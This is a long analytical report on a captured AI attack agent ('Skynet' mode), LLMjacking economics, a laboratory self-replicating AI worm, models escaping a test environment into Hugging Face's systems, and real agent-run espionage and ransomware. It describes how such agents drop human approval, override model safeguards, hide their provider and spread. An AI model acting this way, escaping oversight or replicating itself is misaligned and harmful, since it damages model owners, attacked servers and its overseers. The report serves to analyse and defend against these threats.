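TrendAI's records also suggest that requiring a login may help keep intruders out. In January, a decoy that refused anonymous access received the same sequence of requests as a neighbouring decoy that was compromised, but the intruders did not get in. TrendAI does not claim that this setting stopped them, although it could find no clearer difference between the two decoys.

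## What the agent was instructed to do

Under the instructions that reached Symantec's decoy, a hijacked model plans the attack and the operators' own software carries it out against a third party's server. A successful attack would therefore have two kinds of victim, the owner of the hijacked model and the owner of the server, and neither would see much of what was going on.

### One step, from request to result

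Suppose a university has left a model open to the internet, and the agent is using it to examine an online shop. The operators' program sends the university's model the instructions, the tool descriptions and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns the name of a tool, in this case one that identifies the software the shop's website runs on, and the details the tool needs. The program runs the tool, which contacts the shop and gets a response. The program then adds the response to the record and sends everything back to the university's model for the next action.

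The university and the shop never contact each other. The university may notice a busy processor or, if strangers are reaching a paid account through its gateway, a growing bill. Anyone who read the requests would soon see what they were for, but an owner who has forgotten that a model is open is probably not reading them. The shop's logs show connections from the operators' tools, but do not show that a model at a university chose them. An investigator starting from the shop would probably need evidence from the operators' systems to find the university.

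Symantec counts both owners as victims, according to Punto Informatico. The model's owner pays for the computing, while the owner of the attacked server loses credentials and processing power. Antipov, in the article of 27 October, adds lost data and says there would be victims only if the agent succeeded. But the agent needs much less success to harm the model's owner than the server's owner. The university starts paying as soon as its model answers a request, even if every attack the model plans fails.

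The two groups can overlap. A company might leave its AI gateway open and also run a website with a known flaw, in which case it could pay for the AI use that goes into planning an attack on its own site. Customers listed in a stolen database would also be harmed, although they own neither the gateway nor the website.

### The 74 tools

A model can request a tool only if it has that tool's definition, a short text with the tool's name, its purpose and the information it needs to run. The captured request contained about 74 of these definitions, for tools that cover most of an ordinary attack, from finding a target to keeping control of it.

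The reconnaissance tools scan the internet for machines that may be open to attack. Other tools exploit common web frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build websites. Thousands of sites may use the same framework, so a tool that exploits a flaw in it can work on any site whose owner has not installed the fix. In the 23 October article, Antipov also mentions a tool for reaching an organisation's internal systems through a vulnerable public server.

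The agent also had tools for copying databases and harvesting credentials such as passwords and API keys. Its botnet tools were for controlling machines that attackers had already infected. These tools suggest that the operators had a botnet or planned to build one, but the published accounts do not identify any infected machines.

Markovic reports that the instructions included their own summary of the tools, which named only a handful. The operators may have kept adding tools without updating the summary, combined material from several sources, or listed only the tools they expected the model to use most. The short summary would not stop the agent from working, because the model could still read the full tool definitions. However, a long list of tools takes up space in each request, and a small model may struggle to choose well from it.

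The count of 74 tools is weak evidence of how capable the agent was, because Symantec received only descriptions of the tools and not their code, which stayed with the operators. Some tools may have been broken or unfinished, or may have exploited flaws that most owners fixed years ago. Several descriptions could also cover variations on one function. The list is better evidence of what the operators wanted, which was access to many kinds of server and several ways to profit from each.

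The instructions were also meant to override the safeguards of commercial models, so the operators apparently expected to reach such models and feared they would refuse.

### Skynet mode

Skynet mode removed the usual pause for human approval before risky steps and instructed the model to run its tools without asking permission.

The instructions also required the model to continue after a success. An agent normally stops when it finishes its task, but this task had no natural end. Antipov's article of 27 October describes a cycle in which the agent finds servers, breaks into them, starts hidden miners and returns to earlier targets. Poireault lists reinfecting compromised systems among the actions the operators planned.

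Returning to earlier targets makes sense for a mining operation because infections often do not last. An owner may notice a slow server and remove the miner, or a rival may remove it, as an intruder did with competitors' programs on one of TrendAI's decoys. If the owner has removed the miner but not repaired the flaw, the agent can get in again the same way. The operators' program would have to store a list of earlier targets and supply it to the agent.

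"Infecting" a server here means installing the operators' software on it, such as a miner, not that the language model copies itself there. A capable model is usually a very large file that needs powerful hardware, and the agent used models that were already running. Neither Markovic nor Poireault describes an instruction for the agent to install copies of itself.

Written instructions can't guarantee this behaviour. A model may still stop to ask a question, wrongly report that it has finished, or repeat an action that has already failed. The operators' program runs the tools and starts the next step, so if it were built to wait for a human's approval, it would still wait regardless of the instructions. The operators controlled both the program and the instructions and could remove the pause from each, but the decoy received only what they sent to the model.

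### What a limit of 100,000 steps means

The instructions allowed the agent up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Developers commonly limit the number of steps so that a stuck agent does not run forever and leave them with a huge bill. The operators of the Skynet agent had less reason to set a low limit, since they meant somebody else to pay. Raising the limit to a million would not have made the agent more capable.

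Steps also measure activity rather than progress. If the agent used 50 steps per server, 100,000 steps would be enough for 2,000 servers, but it could also use all 100,000 asking one server the same question over and over.

For comparison, in an attack in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the models took autonomously over four and a half days. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds, and at that pace 100,000 actions would take almost 26 days.

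So a run of thousands of actions is possible, but the Skynet agent's limit is more than five times the Hugging Face total. That total also came from GPT-5.6 Sol and a frontier model that OpenAI had not released, while most of the exposed models an internet scanner finds are small. An agent running on a succession of small models on strangers' computers would probably make more mistakes, and it would have to find a new model whenever an owner closed an endpoint.

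Memory is another obstacle, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If each step added 500 tokens to the record of the agent's work, 100,000 steps would produce 50 million tokens, far more than models usually accept in one request. A long-running agent therefore needs a program that shortens the record or stores parts of it elsewhere. The models in the Hugging Face attack faced a similar problem when individual sessions ended, and they kept track of their work using public text-sharing and file-sharing services.

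The Skynet agent's goal was to find any vulnerable server, so unlike an agent attacking a single company, it could give up on a difficult target and try the next. It could make many mistakes over a long run and still infect some machines, as long as it noticed when it was stuck. The operators could also start a new run when one ended, or run several copies at once, so the 100,000-step limit does not cap the total damage. The limit also does not show that the agent could keep working for that many steps.

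### The miner request a day later

A day after the agent's instructions arrived, the decoy received a request from a different address containing a disguised script for installing the Monero miner XMRig. The script could prepare the miner for machines that lacked a ready-made version. It would have hidden the miner and deleted logs that might have revealed it.

Markovic writes that whoever wrote the script seems to have had camera servers in mind, which are computers that receive video from cameras and pass it on to viewers. According to Antipov's article of 23 October, the script looked for folders belonging to a video-streaming program used in surveillance systems and smart homes. A camera server can be a convenient place to hide a miner, because it runs day and night and its owner may rarely check anything except the picture.

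None of the published accounts reports that Symantec linked the two requests to the same operators. Poireault calls the script part of "a separate request", and Antipov uses a similar phrase. Markovic presents it as a follow-up to the agent's instructions but does not say who sent it.

A single sender is still likely, but hijacked computers are very often used for mining, so a second miner operator could have found the decoy by chance. The focus on cameras is also a slight mismatch, since the accounts of the agent's tools mention web frameworks and databases but not camera software.

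If the requests came from the same sender, the operators may have been using the model both to plan long attacks and to help with single tasks. If not, the Skynet agent's instructions still show that its operators intended to mine, but the script doesn't show which miner they would have used or which machines they preferred.

### Whether any of it was new

Symantec's researchers said that none of the agent's techniques was new, and the available evidence supports this. Criminals were scanning for vulnerable websites, stealing databases and installing miners long before language models existed. Planning an attack with a stranger's model is more recent, but Zenity Labs had caught people using its decoy models to power attack tools months before Symantec's report.

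Other attackers who use agents also seem to rely on familiar methods. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns tracked by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attackers' autonomous agents used standard tools to break into several kinds of system.

An attack can be dangerous even if its methods are familiar. The AI company Anthropic gave its maximum risk score, 100, to an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, even though the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. The campaign stood out for how they used an agent to coordinate those techniques. Counting new techniques would therefore not have revealed the main reason for concern, and the same may be true of the Skynet agent.

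The Anthropic case also weakens Symantec's broader claim that the Skynet agent "marks a shift" towards building AI into attack tools, because attackers had made an agent central to a campaign almost a year earlier. Symantec was also not the first to find an agent combined with a botnet. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026), published in September, describes a botnet built around an AI agent. The botnet takes over servers whose owners have left Docker, a system for running packaged software, open to strangers, and then spreads to other machines within reach. Its operators control a tool on the infected machines through the messaging app Telegram.

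The Skynet agent was instructed to hijack a stranger's language model, use it to plan break-ins, and keep going without asking a human. That combination may be new, but each part had appeared before October 2026. Symantec's discovery is better evidence that an existing trend had reached ordinary for-profit crime than that the trend began there.

### Whether the agent lowers the skill needed

Symantec also judges that combining these techniques in one agent lets less skilled attackers run a broad campaign. "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work," the researchers wrote in their report, as quoted by Poireault. This is plausible because someone who breaks into servers by hand has to recognise the software on each one, choose a suitable tool, understand the error when it fails and decide what to try next. A capable model can do much of this for many servers in a row.

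However, the comparison should be with the ordinary programs attackers already had, rather than with a person who works entirely by hand. These programs scan for a known flaw, exploit it and install a miner on every vulnerable machine they find, and a beginner can run one without understanding it. For this kind of attack, a language model may add very little, and it makes the process slower and less predictable. It should help more when a server behaves in a way the program's author did not foresee, because a fixed script would fail there and a model might find another route.

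Anthropic expects dangerous attackers to be distinguished increasingly by their scaffolding, the code and tools they build around a model so that it can carry out the stages of an attack by itself. Somebody had to write or collect the Skynet agent's tools, connect them to a model and find working endpoints. This takes skill, although public packages such as HexStrike AI reduce the work. The agent would make attacks easier mainly for people who received a finished copy, and nobody has reported that its operators sold or shared it.

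Even with a finished copy of the agent, a beginner could have trouble telling whether it was succeeding. A model can report a break-in that never happened or spend hours on a decoy. The Skynet agent's operators, who had presumably built it themselves, sent their full instructions to a fake model. A beginner would be at least as likely to make that mistake and less likely to notice it.

Symantec had argued earlier, in *Growing Number of Threats Leveraging AI*, that language models lower the barrier for many attackers by helping them write phishing emails, as well as malicious code that would normally take expertise. The same page promotes Symantec's security products, which gives the company a commercial interest in the claim. That does not make the claim wrong, but the capture adds little support for it, because the decoy never tested whether the agent worked or how much its operators knew.

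A proper test would give beginners and experienced attackers the same practice servers, with and without the agent. It would directly support Symantec's judgement if beginners with the agent broke into many more servers than beginners with ordinary automated tools. The size of the difference would probably depend heavily on which model the agent used.

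## Who pays, and whether the attack could sustain itself

A better model would make the Skynet agent more dangerous, but it would also cost more to run. The operators meant to make strangers pay that cost and to keep whatever the agent earned. Criminals have been running up other people's AI bills since at least 2024, so there is some evidence of what victims lose and what attackers gain. There is much less evidence for the claim in some press reports that the attacks would be "self-sustaining".

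### From one break-in to a trade in access

Sysdig coined "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after its researchers saw an intruder use stolen cloud credentials to look for language models. The intruder had taken the credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and targeted ten AI services. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody intervened, according to *LLMjacking*, Malware News' repost of the company's announcement.

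Markovic reports that Laravel is also among the frameworks the Skynet agent had tools to exploit. The operators apparently wanted their agent to do by itself what the 2024 intruder had done, breaking into a website and looking for credentials to something more valuable.

Later in 2024, Sysdig raised its estimate of the victim's cost to more than $100,000 a day if the attacker used Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models. CyberInsider reports that attackers had begun to switch on models that account owners had never activated. A company that didn't use AI could therefore face a large AI bill. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's Bedrock on 11 July 2024 alone.

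The name "LLMjacking" is modelled on "cryptojacking", the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and Sysdig has since called LLMjacking "the new cryptomining". The comparison is only partly right, because mining produces coins that the attacker can spend, while a stolen model produces text that the attacker has to find a use for or sell.

Sysdig's first announcement mentioned selling access as a possible motive. Pillar Security later recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 in a campaign it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Criminals looked for exposed endpoints, checked which ones worked and sold access to them. One attacker can contact the same system many times, so 35,000 sessions does not mean 35,000 victims. Techzine reports that buyers in the first large-scale LLMjacking campaign paid 40 to 60% less than the retail price.

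Google noticed a similar division of labour in 2026. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others, whom Google calls "LLM Mixers", combine access from many victims and resell it through a single service. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's prediction that this specialisation will sustain a growing illegal market. Combining access probably makes the service more reliable, since a reseller who loses one victim's account can send requests through another.

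*Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours") (Antipov, 2026) describes hackers who sold unlimited AI use for $60 while a victim received a bill for almost $1 million. The hackers could offer that price because they weren't paying for the tokens. An honest reseller would struggle to match it, since a single customer running an agent all day could easily use more than $60 worth.

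### How large the losses are

The $1 million in many headlines comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026. It draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, handled that year in finance, retail, technology and transport. Google reports that fraudulent charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and that at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the intruder's access.

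Neither figure is an average, and "some organisations" could mean a few or many. Companies are more likely to call in Mandiant after a serious incident, so its cases probably overstate the typical loss. Victims may also pay less than they were billed if the provider later cancels some of the charges. The totals may include more than model use, because Muncaster reports that intruders also rented powerful processors on their victims' accounts.

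The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that attackers most often got in through a stolen or exposed cloud credential. Most of these losses therefore probably did not come from the kind of open endpoint that Symantec imitated. One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, used a badly configured key to get into a company's cloud system and reach a language model. It also ran a web page that tricked people into handing over access to their own AI accounts.

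A stolen cloud credential can be much more expensive for its owner than an open model on a home computer. The home computer's processor limits how much work it can do, and the owner pays for the electricity. A cloud account can handle many requests at once and bill the owner for all of them. An open AI gateway is closer to the cloud account in cost because it gives access to paid models.

Other security companies have reported similar sums. Shivam (2026) reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike found a case with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Smith describes in *AI Token Jacking* a case handled by Unit 42, in which charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. Criminals were feeding stolen keys into resale services within minutes of obtaining them. These reports may describe some of the same victims,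 so adding up the losses would be misleading.

Small customers can lose more relative to their usual spending. CPO Magazine repeats a Google Gemini user's claim that, after somebody stole a key, they were charged $82,314.44 in about a day. The user reported normally spending $180 a month, so the charges equaled about 38 years of usual spending. The story spread on social media and is based on what the user said, but the amount is consistent with the daily charges that Google reports.

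### What 100,000 steps could cost a stranger

None of these cases involved the Skynet agent, and nobody has published figures on its costs. A rough calculation can still show how much 100,000 steps, the agent's limit, might cost the owner of a hijacked model.

Suppose each step sends the model 20,000 tokens, made up of the instructions, the 74 tool descriptions and a shortened record of the work so far. Suppose also the model replies with 500 tokens, enough for some reasoning and the name of a tool. Over 100,000 steps, the model would read 2 billion tokens and write 50 million.

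The price depends on the model. In 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model. At these rates the calculation is:

- reading: 2,000 million tokens × $3 per million = $6,000
- writing: 50 million tokens × $15 per million = $750
- total: $6,750, or just under 7 cents a step

The token counts are guesses and newer models have different prices, so the result is only a rough estimate. Reading input accounts for almost 90% of the cost, because the program resends the same instructions and tool descriptions at every step. If the record grew until each request contained 100,000 tokens, the total would rise to $30,750.

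Providers discount this kind of repetition through caching, which means they store the part of a request that stays the same and charge less to read it again. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading stored text cost a tenth of the normal price, while storing new text cost 25% more. If 18,000 of the 20,000 tokens at each step came from storage, reading them would cost $540 over the whole run. Storing the other 2,000 would cost $750, and the model's replies another $750, for a total of $2,040.

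The Skynet agent might not get the full discount. Stored text expires after a short time and belongs to one account, so an agent that moved between strangers' endpoints would have to have its text stored again at each one. Shortening the record can also change text that the provider has already stored, and the provider then charges the full price for it. The operators would have little reason to fix this, since the victim would get the savings.

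A self-hosted model has no price per token. Suppose each step takes ten seconds and the computer draws an extra 500 watts while it works. The run would take 278 hours, or nearly 12 days, and use about 139 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner would pay about $28. An owner who rents a suitable server for $2 an hour would pay $556 for the same time, though they might have spent most of that anyway.

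| Model that the agent uses | Assumed price | Cost of 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted, on the owner's computer | 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | $28 |
| Self-hosted, on a rented server | $2 an hour | $556 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with caching | 2025 prices, as above | $2,040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without caching | $3 read, $15 written, per million tokens | $6,750 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, without caching | $15 read, $75 written, per million tokens | $33,750 |

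Someone who left a small model open at home might therefore never notice the cost, while a company with an open gateway could lose the price of a new car. Slower service may bother the home user more than the electricity bill.

The calculation also suggests that the largest losses are more likely to come from large resale services with many customers, or from automated use at the speed CrowdStrike saw, than from agents planning attacks. The models in the Hugging Face attack took an action about every 22 seconds. An agent working at that pace would take about 3,900 steps a day, which would cost $265 at the Sonnet price without caching. Nearly 400 such agents would have to run at once to reach the $100,000 a day that Google reports. If the Skynet agent worked as planned, its use of the model would probably be one of the smaller charges on a hijacked account.

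### What the operators would gain

Saving $6,750 is useful to a small criminal operation, but it may matter less than anonymity and protection from bans, which Symantec lists among the attackers' gains, according to Poireault.

The anonymity is limited because the owner of an exposed model can record where requests come from and what they contain, as Symantec did. Le Fil IA argues that the attack is harder to trace because the requests appear to come from legitimate infrastructure. This holds for a company such as OpenAI, which would see only requests from a customer's gateway, but not for the owner of the attacked server, because the operators' own tools would connect to it.

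If a provider detects attack planning on a hijacked account and closes the account, the victim may lose access to a service that its business depends on, in addition to paying for the attacker's use.

Mining would bring in money directly, but possibly very little. Darktrace investigated a separate campaign whose malware appeared to be written by a language model. The campaign had infected 91 machines and earned about £5, or between 5 and 6 pence per machine. The attacker would probably have earned more over a longer time, but at that yield per machine, paying for the uncached Sonnet run in the example would take about a thousand times as much income, or more than 90,000 infected machines.

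An attacker who pays for AI would therefore lose money on such a campaign. For an attacker who uses a stolen model, the £5 is almost all profit, because strangers pay for the planning, the processors and the electricity. Low mining income doesn't make the scheme implausible, because these operators could keep earning a few pounds while causing thousands of dollars of damage.

The operators still need computers to run their tools and some way to turn the coins into ordinary money. They also had to spend time building the agent, and a programmer who can build one with 74 tools could probably earn £5 more quickly in other ways, including other crimes.

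A hijacked model may also be worth more to a reseller than to a miner. At 40 to 60% below retail, $6,750 worth of Sonnet use would sell for between $2,700 and $4,050. If the operators used a paid account to plan mining attacks, they would give up the chance to sell that access. Muncaster reports that Google expects cybercriminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking because it is so lucrative. By that reasoning, the Skynet agent's operators would seem to earn more by selling access to hijacked models than by using them to install miners, as the agent plans to do.

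There are several possible explanations. Many exposed models are too small for anyone to want to buy access to them, so using one to plan attacks forgoes almost no resale income. The operators may also have had no contact with resellers, while anyone can sell mined coins. The agent also had orders to steal databases and credentials, and a single key to a company's AI account could easily be worth more than the mining income from 91 machines. The operators may have included the miner to earn a little from servers that contained nothing else of value.

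Antipov reports that the captured prompt instructed the model not to reveal its real provider, a detail that fits the resale trade. This instruction would make little difference to an agent that nobody talks to, but it would help a seller who offers customers one company's model under another name. The operators may have copied it from such a service, or they may have been customers or sellers themselves. The instruction is weak evidence for any of these, since attackers often assemble prompts from text they find elsewhere.

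### Three meanings of "self-sustaining"

An article about the Skynet agent on The Decoder, an AI news site, has a web address ending in "self-sustaining cyberattacks". The phrase could mean three things, and the evidence differs for each.

In the weakest sense, the attack sustains itself if its operators don't have to buy any AI. The agent uses one stranger's model to find other models and steal API keys, then switches to those when the first model is no longer available. Symantec's material supports the view that the operators wanted the attack to work this way.

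It does not show that the process worked. The decoy had no real model, and the published accounts do not describe the agent moving from one hijacked model to the next. It is also unclear whether the operators' program could do this automatically or whether a person had to copy each new address or key into it. An ordinary scanner could keep searching for endpoints without a model, but the agent would need a working model again before it could plan anything.

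"Self-sustaining" could also mean that income from mining covers the attack's remaining costs. The Symantec material includes a way to earn that income. The agent was supposed to install miners, and the script that arrived a day later would have connected a miner to several mining pools, according to Antipov's article of 23 October. Nobody has reported how much, if anything, the operators earned, and the published parts of the instructions include no direction to spend money.

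For the agent to fund itself in this way, it would have to receive the coins and use them to rent servers or buy access to models. Nothing suggests that it could. If the operators collected the money and paid for the servers themselves, the attack would be a criminal business that covers its costs, as many do. Those costs would be low because the operation gets its models for free.

A self-sustaining attack, in the strongest sense, would run its model on the machines it captures. It could then spread without any outside model, and closing every exposed endpoint would not stop it. The Symantec material does not support calling this attack self-sustaining in that sense. The captured agent depended on models that other people were already running and on the operators' own program to run its tools, so the attack would stop if that program did.

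The miner script makes it seem even less likely that the operators were aiming for this third loop. Its author seems to have been interested in camera servers, which are usually too weak to run a capable language model. XMRig can mine on an ordinary processor, so a machine too weak to serve as a planner can still be used for mining.

### The Toronto worm

Researchers have tested the third loop in a laboratory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm, which is malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. This one uses a language model to break into computers, copies itself to them and continues from there. Most of the team works at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Earlier worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, exploited a fixed set of flaws, so owners could stop them by repairing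 those flaws. The Toronto worm looks for whatever weakness each machine has.

It used a freely available model from 2025 that fits on one powerful graphics processor (GPU). Captured machines with a suitable GPU can run a copy of the model, while weaker ones, such as internet-connected devices, run only the rest of the worm and send requests to a machine that has the model. The attacker therefore needs no account with an AI company, and the owners of the captured machines pay for the computing.

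The team built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware), including servers, workstations and smaller devices, and gave each at least one known type of weakness. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, starting each run with one copy of the worm and giving it no human help.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, a copy seven steps removed from the first. The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found.

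Single attempts failed more often than these totals suggest. The worm found the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%. Once it had control, it copied itself 88% of the time. It reached most of the network because different copies kept returning to machines that had resisted earlier attempts. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts would break into a machine 82% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a machine that resists one copy will often resist the next. But the calculation shows how an unreliable model can still do a lot of damage if it can keep trying at no cost.

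Errors in the model's attack code caused about two thirds of the failed break-ins, even though the model had chosen a suitable approach. It did worst against websites, Windows systems and machines that required stolen passwords, with success rates between 34% and 49%. The result for websites is relevant to the Skynet agent, whose tools were largely for attacking web software. But that agent came with ready-made exploits, so its model would have had less code to write and fewer chances to make such errors.

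The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can do this does not have to wait for a newer model to exploit a new flaw.

Guan and colleagues write on the project's website that the worm took about five days to reach half the network because it sent the model hundreds of requests for each target. Traditional worms can spread much faster. The researchers expect the gap to shrink as models and processors improve.

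### Whether the third loop closed

Guan and colleagues conclude that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical". Their experiments support much of this, but the team tested the worm's spread separately from its ability to run on captured GPUs. In the 15 main runs, all copies used a shared pool of the researchers' GPUs, because the team had only 30 and wanted to run several networks at once. When the worm captured a machine that was supposed to have a GPU, it started more copies of itself but did not have to set up the model there.

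In a second experiment, the team gave machines real GPUs. The worm installed the model, got it working and started a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). So the worm could perform each part of the loop, but the seven-day runs do not show how long it would have lasted on captured GPUs alone.

The researchers acknowledge that their spread times may be too fast, because a real worm might start with one GPU, and its many copies might have to wait to use it. They argue that the success rates still hold, since a copy that fails to set up a new model can go back to one that is already running. But if the attacker began with a single GPU and lost it before capturing another, no copy would have a model to go back to. Only five of the 33 machines in the network had the GPU role, and many real offices have no GPU with the 80 gigabytes of memory that the model was designed to fit.

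The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had a weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. All the machines could reach one another, which the researchers call a worst case. They gave the attack no way to hide, partly to make their work less useful to criminals. A criminal's version might therefore be harder to detect, but it would probably face better-protected machines.

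*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of hidden threats in AI agents, considers the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed, noting that the network was deliberately vulnerable. It adds that ordinary measures, such as fixing flaws and separating parts of a network, would still interrupt the spread. But it accepts the central concern that a worm with enough captured GPUs might keep going after its creator lost control or disappeared.

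Guan and colleagues respond to such objections that the limits come from their prototype and its fairly small model, and that the combination of reasoning, copying and stolen computing would remain dangerous with a better one. This is a convincing reason to expect improvement, since most failures were coding errors and models have become much better at coding. It is less convincing for networks with few weaknesses. A better model might find a way into those too, but the experiment's success rates cannot show how often, because every machine in its network was vulnerable.

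Part of the third loop has already appeared outside the laboratory. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers were running AI models inside cloud systems they had broken into. Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. The models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and Techzine reports that the group used them this way to avoid monitoring by commercial AI providers. Like the Toronto worm, the hackers ran their AI on victims' machines, but neither account describes the models copying themselves to other machines.

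## How much of a real attack AI agents have carried out

Symantec's decoy could not show whether the Skynet agent would have worked, but other attackers have used agents against real organisations, and several companies have published accounts of those attacks. The agent's share of the work varies widely. In some attacks, a person approved each break-in and a model did most of the work in between. In others, a person gave one instruction and left the rest to the agent. Reports call both kinds of attack "autonomous", so it helps to ask who chose the target, who approved the risky steps, where the model came from and what the attackers got.

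### An attack tool that ran on a stranger's model

The intruder Sysdig observed on 12 June 2026 is the closest precedent for the Skynet agent, because the intruder used a model on an Ollama server that its owner had left open. Clark describes four sessions on 12 and 14 June, lasting a total of about 15 hours. The intruder's software gave the model one small job at a time, such as identifying the program on a target or searching a stolen file for passwords. Another set of instructions put the model in charge of the whole attack. Sysdig could read the instructions because the software sent them with every request, as the Skynet agent did.

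In one version, the model could only suggest an attack, and ordinary software then checked whether it had worked. This suits someone who uses free models, because small ones make many mistakes and may wrongly report success. Three of the models the tool requested had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, which is small even for an exposed server. The tool also requested commercial models that Ollama does not offer. Clark infers that the intruder had switched it from paid services to the free server.

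A person was still developing the tool while it ran. New jobs appeared during the first session, and the developer rewrote some of the instructions twice. All the targets were on private networks, and some seemed to belong to Hack The Box, a training service for security testers. Sysdig therefore found no victim apart from the model's owner. Clark says that the tool could have a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission would still be illegal. The case shows that someone could run a complex attack tool on a stranger's model for hours, but not that the tool could break into a real company.

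There is evidence that LLMjacking with stolen keys has had real victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals whom the company suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to release it. The criminals stole AI keys during several break-ins, and one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

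The Skynet agent's operators seem to have wanted a similar cycle. In Anthropic's case, though, a person apparently switched to the stolen key, which seems to have given access to Claude.

### Large thefts with little human work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

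The "tactical" work doesn't include the biggest decisions, which people made. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided what data to take. This took them little time. In one example, the agent worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and the person's part took 5 to 20 minutes.

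If the longer reviews went with the longer runs, people accounted for about 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples. Anthropic attributes 10 to 20% of the total effort to people, but does not explain how it calculated the human or AI share. The decisions that people kept for themselves are more informative than the percentage. The Skynet agent's instructions removed this kind of human approval.

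The reviews also showed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a lot since then. False reports may also matter less to a mining operation than to a spy agency, because a working miner earns coins even if the agent describes it incorrectly.

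In a more recent theft, a financially motivated attacker used several agents to collect other organisations' credentials in less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and ready-made instructions for agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group published the case on 8 September in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), but the attack took place between April and June, according to CyberInsider.

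Press accounts disagree about whether agents took part in the break-in. CyberInsider writes that the attacker broke into a company's cloud system and then began using agents. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attackers also used agents to break in, before the agents planned, built and carried out the theft. The difference matters because an agent that starts inside a company's cloud can skip what may be the hardest part of an attack.

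Anthropic's September report describes a theft on a similar scale. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login records, which keep users signed in, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a suspected Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. When people stepped in, it was mostly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

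Anthropic warns that it selected these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how well a typical attacker does.

### A useless ransom demand and an agent that got nowhere

Ransomware makes a victim's data unreadable so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring it. On 1 July 2026, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what Sysdig considers the first complete ransomware attack run by an AI agent. Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER. The agent broke into a Langflow server, searched it for passwords and keys, and then attacked a second server that held a company's databases. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

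People did some of the work before the agent started. Clark said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a human had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also had an administrator's password for the database server, which Sysdig did not see it steal. Clark's report leaves open where the password came from, while CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. If so, the agent did not have to find its own way into the main target.

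Paying the ransom would not have brought the victim's data back, because the agent displayed the key for unlocking it once but never stored it or sent it anywhere. The attacker may not have received the money either. The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data. But the address also belongs to an active account that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have chosen it deliberately. Clark could not tell which explanation was right.

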